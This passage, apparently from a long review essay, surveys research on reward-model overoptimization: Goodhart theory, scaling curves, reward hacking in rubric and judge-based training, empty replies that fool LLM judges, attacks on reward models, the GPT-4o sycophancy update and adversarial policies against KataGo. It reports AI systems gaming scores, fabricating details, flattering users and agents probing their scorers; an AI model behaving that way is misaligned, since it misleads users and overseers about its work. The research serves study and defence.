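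Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether a penalty on KL divergence protects true value when the score contains errors.

With heavy-tailed scores it may not. Suppose the starting policy's scores follow the power law above. Build a new policy that behaves almost identically but, 0.5% of the time, gives an answer that scores over 1,000. This raises the average score by more than 5. The old policy gave such answers with a probability of one in a billion, so the KL divergence is roughly

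0.005 × log(0.005 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.08 nats

or 0.07 after allowing for the other answers. If the new policy aims for scores over 100,000 and does so only 0.005% of the time, it gains at least as much for about 0.001 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved the general version: for heavy-tailed scores, some policy reaches any average score you like at a KL divergence as small as you like.

If true value has a light tail, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy has almost the same average true value. So some policies get enormous scores but are no better than the starting policy, an outcome called catastrophic Goodhart.

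Light tails make large scores expensive. If the starting scores are standard normal, raising their average by d costs at least d²/2 nats, so a gain of 5 costs 12.5 nats. True value also gets its share. Because the score is a sum, the factor e^(score/β) by which the best penalized policy multiplies each old probability splits in two:

e^(score/β) = e^(true value/β) · e^(error/β)

If true value and error are independent, the penalty rule raises each separately. With standard deviations of 1 for true value and 0.5 for error, true value rises by 1/β and error by 0.25/β, so true value again makes up 80% of the total gain. Kwa and colleagues proved more generally that if both parts are independent and light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then average true value grows without limit as β falls to zero. If the error is heavy-tailed, the factor e^(error/β) grows faster than the probability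 of large errors falls, and the rule no longer yields a best policy.

The heavy-tail theorem shows that bad policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues thought that score and divergence would more likely both grow under a fixed KL penalty, which might leave room for real gains. They worried more about developers who hold the KL divergence at a fixed target, because the policy can then raise its score by making its rare exploits more extreme. A similar problem can arise without KL regularization. If an agent picks at random among plans that score above a threshold, and the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually returns the average true value to where it started.

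When scoring errors follow a power law, an agent can safely be only slightly selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied this case with true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their results suggest that selecting a smaller fraction of plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) can backfire, where ρ is the correlation between score and true value. That threshold is about half of all plans at a correlation of 0.9, and about 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. But if true value has a heavier tail than the error, the highest scores mostly belong to excellent plans, and more search is a good idea.

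Kwa and colleagues also examined two open reward models, one built on a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, on one with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 random strings with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 strings written by a chat model. Most of the score distributions looked normal or at least light-tailed, although Starling's distribution for random strings was ambiguous.

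They then used an algorithm to search for high-scoring strings. A policy that gave the best one 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of score, which is far too much divergence for too little gain to cause catastrophic Goodhart. This is good evidence about those models and that search, but it does not rule out rarer errors, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. The models are also small and now old.

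### Errors that favour bad plans

If a value model's errors are heavy-tailed and independent of true value, extreme optimization is useless because the agent ends up with an average plan. The trap was much worse because the most overrated plan was also terrible. True value falls below its starting level only if the model tends to overrate bad plans in particular.

A weaker connection is enough to limit the benefit of light tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true value is standard normal. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The score is then right on average at every level of true value. But very high scores almost always come from mediocre plans with large errors, because those errors reach much further than true value does. As the threshold rises, average true value approaches 1, whereas independent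 light-tailed errors would let it grow without limit. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at zero. But a plan worth nearly 1 needs a smaller error to reach a high score than a plan worth nothing, so plans worth nearly 1 come to dominate.)

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but worse plans have errors with heavier tails. A very high score is then most likely to belong to a very bad plan, and as the agent becomes choosier, the average true value of the plans it picks falls towards minus infinity.

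Majka and El-Mhamdi found that lighter-tailed errors can be more dangerous than heavier-tailed ones. In their example, true value cannot fall below zero, and the errors follow a power law and tend to be largest when true value is small. Optimization drives true value to zero, and it does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. The relationship between error and true value can matter more than the heaviness of the tail.

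El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a simple recommender system whose designers underestimate how addictive its content is. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the designers' measure correlated at 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on the measure achieved a real satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. This invented example shows how an error can arise from the system's own effect on its users.

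Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, so they suspect that the overoptimization seen in earlier experiments comes from dependence between a reward model's error and the true value of an output. Optimizing for high error may bring out features that people dislike. They also acknowledged that a better search might find heavy tails, or that the reward models in the earlier experiments might have had them.

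### Proxies that leave something out

Scarcity is a general reason to expect errors to coincide with bad outcomes. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a machine whose proxy covers only some of the things people care about. More of each thing is better, but the world can hold only so much of them all at once, so the machine can keep increasing the things its proxy measures only by reducing the others.

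One of their examples is a website that ranks posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers find the last two hard to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality.

In an invented example, revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being start at 7 each. True value, the sum of all four, is 16, and the proxy, the sum of revenue and quality, is 2. As the system raises revenue and quality together, true value rises to 20, when all four are at 5. The proxy is then 10 and can still rise. If nothing can go below zero, the system stops when revenue and quality are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. The proxy and true value are then both about 14.1, which is less than the true value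 at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the machine's optimization converges, every good omitted from its proxy ends at its minimum. Their main theorem assumes that, for any level of true value, the set of possible states at or above that level is closed and bounded. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves people below any given level of true value, however low, provided that an omitted good can fall far enough. The result does not depend on the optimization algorithm.

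The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Each extra unit of revenue is worth less than the one before, or requires giving up more of something else. Without the condition, the machine can push some incomplete proxy to its maximum while true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

The conclusion also fails if the machine holds every omitted good constant, because any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain. People can also keep replacing the proxy with whatever matters most at the moment, but this guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If the machine may be wasteful, no strategy guarantees a better result than switching it off at once.

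A learned value model can omit something even if it is able to take account of everything it observes. For example, it may ignore community well-being if that never varied in the comparisons it learned from. More comparisons of the same kind would not fix this.

### Low average error and high regret

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove a theorem about the danger of judging a reward model by its average error. They measure the outcome by regret, which is how far the policy trained on the reward model falls short of the best possible one.

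*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* proves that if the data distribution is fixed and covers every possibility, a low enough average error in the reward model guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error, however small, there are data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to high regret.

A finite list of plans shows how both can be true. Suppose the least likely plan has probability p in the test data, and the average error is ε. The agent picks the plan with the highest score. Its regret can be no more than the size of the error on the plan it chose plus the size of the error on the best plan. Each of those errors counts towards the average with a weight of at least p, so

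regret ≤ ε / p

A small enough average error ε keeps regret small for a given p, but the guarantee becomes worthless as p shrinks and ε stays the same. In a list of one million plans with a single trap, p is one in a million and ε is 0.00011, so the guarantee only limits regret to 110. The actual regret is about 105, because the agent gets −100 when it could have had nearly 5. For a language model, p is far smaller than one in 10^2000, so no achievable average error is low enough to make the guarantee useful.

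Fluri and colleagues found similar problems when developers add a penalty such as KL divergence. Their worst-case theorem shows that a harmful reward model can have a low test error, but it does not establish how often training produces one.

More recent theory gives guarantees that hold near the starting policy and weaken with distance. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) assumes only that score and true value have a correlation of at least ρ under the starting policy. If both have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 there, and s is the new policy's average score, then

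gain in true value ≥ ρ·s − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − s²)

Here χ² is another measure of how far the policy has moved. It equals the squared ratio of new to old probability, averaged under the old policy, minus 1. It grows very quickly when the new policy makes rare outcomes common.

In the example with normal errors, ρ is about 0.89. For best-of-n, χ² is n²/(2n − 1) − 1, so the guaranteed gain can be compared with the actual gain under normal errors.

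| Plans compared | Guaranteed gain in true value | Actual gain with normal errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.38 |
| 50 | 0.05 | 2.01 |
| 100 | −0.69 | 2.24 |

The guarantee holds only up to about 50 plans. Beyond that, even with a correlation of 0.89, true value can keep rising or can fall below what the agent would achieve without searching, depending on the errors. To predict which will happen, a developer would need to know about the errors on the rare plans that search makes common, and the correlation under the starting policy contains very little information about those.

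## What happened when learned reward models were optimized

To find out how a value model's errors affect optimization, researchers have to optimize against the model and measure the true value of the result. True value here means human judgement, and paying people to rate thousands of answers at every stage of every training run is too expensive. Most experiments therefore use a large "gold" model in place of people. The gold model labels pairs of answers, and researchers train smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimize a policy against a proxy and record the policy's scores from both the proxy and the gold model.

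### The overoptimization curve

In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. When they optimized answers against a proxy, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

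Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the starting policy and the optimized one, and set the starting policy's gold score at 0. Two formulas then fit the gold score:

best-of-n sampling: gold score = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d · (α − β·log d)

Roughly, α measures how quickly optimization raises the gold score, and β measures how strongly the proxy's errors lower it. Under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, or four times as many nats. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance, or 7.4 times as many nats.

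For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2 under best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. With 60,000 samples, the score falls only to 1.16. Losing the whole gain would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion samples. Reinforcement learning can reach much larger KL divergences. In these experiments, its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, although it also used far more nats than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement.

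Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the outcome. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

If the proxy's errors had been normally distributed and independent of true value, more optimization would always have helped a little. Instead, the gold score fell, which Gao and colleagues attributed mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

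Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score rose higher before it began to fall. More training data also helped, but the researchers found no simple formula for its effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing.

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

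### Stronger agents and new agents

Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same distance, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold, although a larger policy might be expected to exploit a proxy sooner.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found that stronger agents often did worse on the true reward. They wrote nine slightly wrong reward formulas by hand for simulations of road traffic, an epidemic and blood sugar control, and for an Atari game. The study therefore involved no learned value model, but it isolates the effect of improving the agent while the reward stays the same. When the researchers made the agent's network 100 to 10,000 times larger, true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly at a particular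 size.

In one traffic task, the agent controlled cars joining a highway. The true goal included short commutes, but the formula rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because the cars on the highway greatly outnumbered those on the ramp, but the average commute got longer because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

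This would have been hard to predict from the small networks, or from the correlation between the formula and the true reward, which was strongly positive in most of the tasks. Stronger agents did not always do worse, though. In the Atari game, one formula rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Agents with larger networks survived longer and also scored more points, which was the true goal.

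In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model that works with one agent also works with another. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new agent from scratch.

The main task was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged body learns to run. The researchers varied how long the first agent practised between rounds of comparisons, from 1 million to 8 million total steps, and kept the number of comparisons fixed. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents on each model. As practice increased, the first agent improved but the new agents got worse.

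The likely reason is that a well-practised agent behaves mostly well, so the comparisons include little bad or middling behaviour. A new agent starts out behaving badly, and the reward model has learned almost nothing about bad behaviour. In a second task, the first agent usually stayed in one of two rooms, and reward models sometimes gave the other room high scores for no reason. Some new agents trained on a single reward model got almost no true reward.

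The environments were small and simple, and the preferences were simulated rather than collected from people. But the results show that a reward model can look good because of the agent that trained with it. That agent's good behavior is therefore weak evidence that another agent can safely optimize the same reward model.

### How far more comparisons help

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, returned to the question of data. They derived a limit on how much any policy can gain from M comparisons if it may move at most K nats from its starting point:

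gain in gold score ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of gold scores and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The limit on distance, K, applies to any policy that starts with no information about which answers are good. The limit on data arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant, and the policy has no information about the rest. At best, it can choose the highest-scoring of those 2pM answers, and the highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

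If every answer is relevant (p = 1), 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations and 300,000 limit it to about 5.2. A hundred times as much data justifies only about 4.6 more nats of optimization.

To test this, they used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 answers to each. The highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached grew with the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to log M and 57% for growth in proportion to M. The first two are therefore hard to distinguish for that proxy, but the square root fit significantly better for the larger proxies when the labels contained no noise.

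The pattern still held, though slightly less closely, when the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels. It also held for an idealized version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

The derivation assumes that one answer's quality gives no information about another's, but neural networks are useful because they generalize across answers. The formula's good fit is therefore better evidence for it than the derivation is. The researchers could also measure the gold score at its peak because they had a gold model. A developer who trains on human comparisons has no gold score to track and may stop optimizing too early or too late.

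### What policies learn from their reward models

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied what policies do to earn extra proxy score. It uses "rent", a term from economics, for any gain in proxy score that the gold score does not match. In experiments with policies from three model families, two gold models, and proxy reward models with matched accuracy, between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score was rent, while the gold score levelled off.

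The two proxies rewarded different styles, and neither checked facts. One gave high scores to confident, specific statements, and policies trained on it made up details about nonexistent things in 97% to 100% of test questions. The other gave high scores to signs of diligence, and policies trained on it deflected factual questions 67% to 98% of the time. A developer comparing the proxies by accuracy would have had no reason to expect this difference.

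Wang and colleagues also checked whether a policy gains an advantage from being related to its reward model. Related policies scored about 0.1 standard deviations higher from the start, but optimization did not widen the difference.

Much recent training uses rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a language model applies to each answer, and the gold score can fall there too. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a medical training run in which the proxy and gold scores both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy had risen to 72% and the gap between them had widened from 29 points to 44, which puts the gold score at about 28%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell by 22 points.

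A rubric can fail because the judge marks a criterion as met when it is not, or because the rubric leaves out something important. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates these causes by comparing the training judge with a panel of three more capable models. Even strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The policy improved on the listed criteria and got worse on things the rubric left out, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory of incomplete proxies predicts.

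Updating a reward model during training does not always prevent overoptimization. In one experiment, *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict only an expert model's numerical scores and kept updating it as the policy trained. Each update brought the proxy back into line with the expert, but each time the policy overoptimized the proxy again within 200 steps.

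This can happen without changing a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a system that searched for better prompts. One change raised a score called "rationale alignment" from 23.1% to 80.0% by imitating wording, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects.

### Inputs chosen to mislead

In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found an error in their judge by accident. They were training a language model on reasoning questions when its answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The model had stopped answering the questions, and the judge, a language model with 72 billion parameters that compared each reply with a correct reference answer, was marking replies with no content as correct.

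The researchers then tested other judges on five sets of reasoning questions, using ten replies that contained no answer, such as stray punctuation and stock opening phrases. The table shows how often each judge accepted these replies, alongside its accuracy on a standard test of answer checking.

| Judge | Accuracy on the standard test | Empty replies accepted, average | Empty replies accepted, worst case |
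|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Omni-Judge | 80.2% | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| General-Verifier | 67.7% | 9.7% | 87.0% |

The first five judges scored within about three points of one another on the standard test, but their average rates of accepting empty replies ranged from 6% to 81%. Omni-Judge and General-Verifier, both trained specifically to check answers, were less accurate, but on average they accepted far fewer empty replies than Qwen or Llama.

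How often a judge accepted empty replies also depended on the subject. On average, o1 accepted 17.6% of empty replies to grade-school arithmetic questions and 0.4% of those to competition mathematics questions, while Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 4.7% and 28.2%. A developer who tested either judge only on the subject where it did better could easily have concluded that it was safe to use on the other.

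These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and training one on similar replies, marked as wrong, nearly eliminated this particular flaw. But the judges' task was unusually easy, because they were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it.

Bukharin and colleagues attacked reward models that score answers to open-ended questions, where there is no reference answer to check against. To measure success on the three leading models, they had four people compare 50 pairs of answers for each method without knowing which method had produced them.

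They judged the trained attacker's answer worse, despite its higher score, in 100% of pairs against Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% against Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. Policies trained for too long on each reward model succeeded 18% to 24% of the time. The samples were small, so the 83% and 79% figures could be off by about ten points.

A system can exploit a value model much larger than itself. The attacker started as a language model with 8 billion parameters, and its largest target had 340 billion. Each target also had its own weaknesses. Attacks on the Skywork model transferred weakly to the others, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models, so a list of one value model's errors would be of little use for protecting another.

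A policy will not necessarily learn to exploit every error that researchers can trigger in a reward model. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tests which previously published flaws in language-model judges a policy exploits when it trains against a given judge. The flaws exploited in training matter most to a developer, and testing a judge on ready-made inputs cannot show which ones those are.

### The GPT-4o update

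On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

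The update had added a reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company as saying that this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The company also said that the changes weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. When training rewards a combination of scores, giving one score more weight lets the policy raise that score at the expense of others.

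A thumbs-up records whether a reply pleased someone when they read it. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's mistake was therefore its choice of goal, and a more robust model of thumbs-up clicks would not have prevented it.

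OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the offline tests missed the problem. OpenAI had asked its testers to concentrate on tone and style but gave them no explicit instructions about sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly off, but the company released it because users had responded well in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups of users. A/B tests that measure what users like in the short term miss much the same problems as thumbs-up ratings, so they were a poor check on a model trained to earn those ratings.

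This is the most realistic of these cases because it involved a commercial product and real users. It is also the hardest to interpret. The evidence is a company's diagnosis of its own mistake, not a controlled experiment, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the new signal and how much from the weakening of the old one.

### Stand-in judges and weak optimizers

Apart from the GPT-4o case and Bukharin and colleagues' human ratings, these studies mostly use a model or a formula in place of human judgement. If a gold model and a proxy share a flaw, the experiment counts the flaw as true value, and the damage from optimization looks smaller than it is. A possible example is Bukharin and colleagues' test of the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model, in which people judged 83% of the attacks successful but Llama 3 405B judged only 24% successful. The low figure may be due to the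 judge and the target both coming from Meta's Llama family. DeepSeek-R1, from a different family, judged 71% successful.

Gao and colleagues pointed out that people sometimes choose an option that only appears to be what they want. Experiments with a gold model cannot reveal this further gap between people's choices and what they want, because they measure only how far the proxy departs from the gold model's labels.

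The optimizers are also weaker than the ones the argument is about. Picking the best of 8,192 answers, as Aouad and colleagues did, moves a policy about 8 nats from its starting point. The reinforcement learning runs train language models that write single answers and have no opportunity to gain control of their surroundings. Gao and colleagues did not think their models could deliberately manipulate a proxy, and warned that their formulas might not hold for models that can. The sudden shifts that Pan and colleagues found are a reason to take that warning seriously.

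More capable agents sometimes pursue scores in ways their developers did not intend. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, reported in 2026 that some had gone to great lengths to find out how their tasks would be scored. The scorers were programs rather than learned value models, so this is evidence about what agents will do for a score, not about errors in learned values.

For language models, the experiments therefore give fairly good support to the premises that learned reward models make large overestimates and that optimization favours them. None of the experiments tests whether an agent can reach such errors when it first has to change the world, and the only harms they show are mild ones, such as invented facts and flattery.

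## Whether more capable value models are also more robust

The reward models in these experiments made mistakes even on ordinary answers, so a better model might have fewer errors for an optimizer to exploit. Gao and colleagues' results partly support this, since the gold score rose higher before falling when the proxy reward model was larger. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the safety community had often assumed that robustness would come naturally as systems grew more capable.

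The board game Go is the clearest test of that assumption. Go programs have been far stronger than any human for years, and they are designed to withstand an opponent. They also use a kind of learned value model. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, searches much as AlphaZero does, using a network whose policy output suggests moves and whose value output estimates the chance of winning. It learned to make these estimates from the results of games against itself, not from human judgements, so the true value is indisputable because each game is either won or lost.

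### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker could make only legal moves and could run KataGo's network on any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. The researchers froze KataGo, had the attacker play it repeatedly, and trained the attacker only on its own moves. A program that trains against itself can assume that its opponent chooses moves as it does. The attacker's search instead took the opponent's replies from KataGo's network.

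The attacker began with random weights and would have lost nearly every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started it against an old, weak version. Each time the attacker won often enough, they moved it on to a newer version, and later gave KataGo more search.

Their first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the scoring rules favoured the attacker. It was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then added a rule that forbade early passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

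They trained a second attacker against the patched version. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. Training took 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14% of KataGo's training compute by the researchers' estimate. (A later study put KataGo's total higher, which lowers the share to about 10%.)

This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo playing without search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it uses 4,096 visits per move. (A visit is one pass of the search, which usually examines one new position.) The attacker, using 600 visits per move, won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo at that setting, 82% at one million visits and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each, so the 72% could be off by about 12 points. At ten million visits,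 a single move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker loses to amateurs at Go. But one of the researchers, an expert player, learned its strategy from the game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's value output gave it a better than 99% chance of winning, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured. Part of the error was overestimating how well KataGo would play from a good position, since a competent human who took over early enough would have won. But a few moves before the capture, the value output was still nearly as wrong as it could be.

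KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had exploited either weakness before a dedicated search found it.

### Repairs and new attackers

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a new version that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 processor-days. Using a slightly different ring, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

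*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, each against attackers trained specifically to beat it. The first was the developers' own training on ring positions, which they had continued and expanded. The second was nine rounds of training an attacker against KataGo and then training KataGo against that attacker. The ring weakness might have come from judging a large group by local patterns, so the third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

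| Program attacked | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 512 | 6% | 91% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 9% | 75% |
| Trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 9% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 512 | 5% | 81% |
| After nine rounds of the arms race | 4,096 | 26% | 59% |
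| After nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 26% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 467% | 78% |

Attackers beat all of the defences. The attacker in the first row used an unrelated trick that makes KataGo give away two stones for no reason and so lose the game. The other attackers all used some kind of ring. The vision transformer's attacker needed more compute than its target only because the researchers trained the target briefly. Adapting the original attacker took about 410 processor-days, compared with 563 to train the new program.

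The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. The low-compute attacker that won 81% of games against the arms-race program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little compute. After the nine rounds, KataGo beat every earlier attacker, although the attackers' training had used 18 times as much compute as its own. Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it could train on enough different attacks, and that the main obstacle is the compute needed to find them.

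They also proposed calling such a program "human-robust" if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over and reliably get a much better result. All the defended programs failed even a lenient version of this test, because an amateur can defeat the ring attack almost every time by capturing the stones inside the ring first. People see the variations of the attack as the same trick, but KataGo's network seems to have learned each one nearly separately.

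### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

A more robust model may be less accurate on ordinary inputs, and the most thorough evidence for this comes from image classifiers. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that this loss of accuracy can be unavoidable, even with unlimited data.

In their example, a classifier must decide whether an input's label is +1 or −1. One strong clue matches the label 95% of the time. There are also many weak clues, each a random number whose average is shifted slightly towards the label. If there are 10,000 weak clues, each with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.03 in the label's direction, one alone is right about 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it is right about 99.9% of the time.

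An attacker who may shift each clue by 0.06 can turn every weak clue's average from +0.03 to −0.03. The average of the weak clues is then wrong 99.9% of the time, while the strong clue, which is always +1 or −1, has hardly changed. An attacked input looks exactly like one of the natural inputs on which the strong clue is misleading. These make up 5% of the total. A classifier that is 99% accurate can afford errors on only 1% of inputs, so it can side with the strong clue in at most a fifth of those cases. Under attack it is therefore right at most 0.95 × 0.2 = 19% of the time. In general, if p is the reliability of the strong clue and δ is the ordinary error rate,

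accuracy under attack ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

Something similar may happen in reward models. Length and a confident tone correlate with quality in ordinary answers, so a reward model that uses them predicts human choices better. But a policy can easily change them without improving the answer. Training a reward model to ignore them may therefore make it more robust but less accurate on the standard test. This trade-off may not hold when training data are scarce, as human comparisons often are. Tsipras and colleagues found that, with few examples, training on adversarially perturbed images could improve accuracy on ordinary ones.

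Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

Boundary error is the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly but that an attacker can alter slightly so that the model misclassifies them. One training method lets developers choose how much ordinary accuracy to give up to reduce this error.

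Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used this method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change each pixel by at most 8 steps out of 255. Their best model classified 93.68% of ordinary images correctly and 73.71% of attacked ones, so its ordinary error was about 6% and its boundary error about 20%. The best models trained without this method were nearly 100% accurate on ordinary images.

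They also varied the size of the model and the amount and quality of its training data, and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predicted that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. The best model had taken a little over 10^21. With existing methods, solving even this small problem by scale alone would take an impractical amount of computation, though better algorithms could reduce it.

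The missing 10% was partly due to flaws in the test. Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the attacked images that their best model got wrong, and found that some no longer showed what their label said. For example, an altered image of a horse might look like another animal to people as well. Excluding these images raised the model's score to 79.49%. Studies of reward models need a similar check, because an answer that scores unexpectedly well may really be good.

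Go should have no trade-off between robustness and ordinary performance, because the best possible player would also be the most robust. But at 4,096 visits each, the program that had been through the nine-round arms race lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo. The researchers had accepted some loss of strength when they chose how many games it would play against attackers. Making a model more robust can therefore reduce its ordinary performance even where theory allows both.

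### Model size and compute

Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, compared language models over a much wider range of sizes, from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They turned the models into classifiers for six tasks. Two of these used human preference data about helpfulness and harmlessness, which makes them similar to reward modelling. The main attack added ten tokens to the end of a text and repeatedly changed them to make the model more likely to be wrong. The researchers counted how often this turned a correct answer into an incorrect one.

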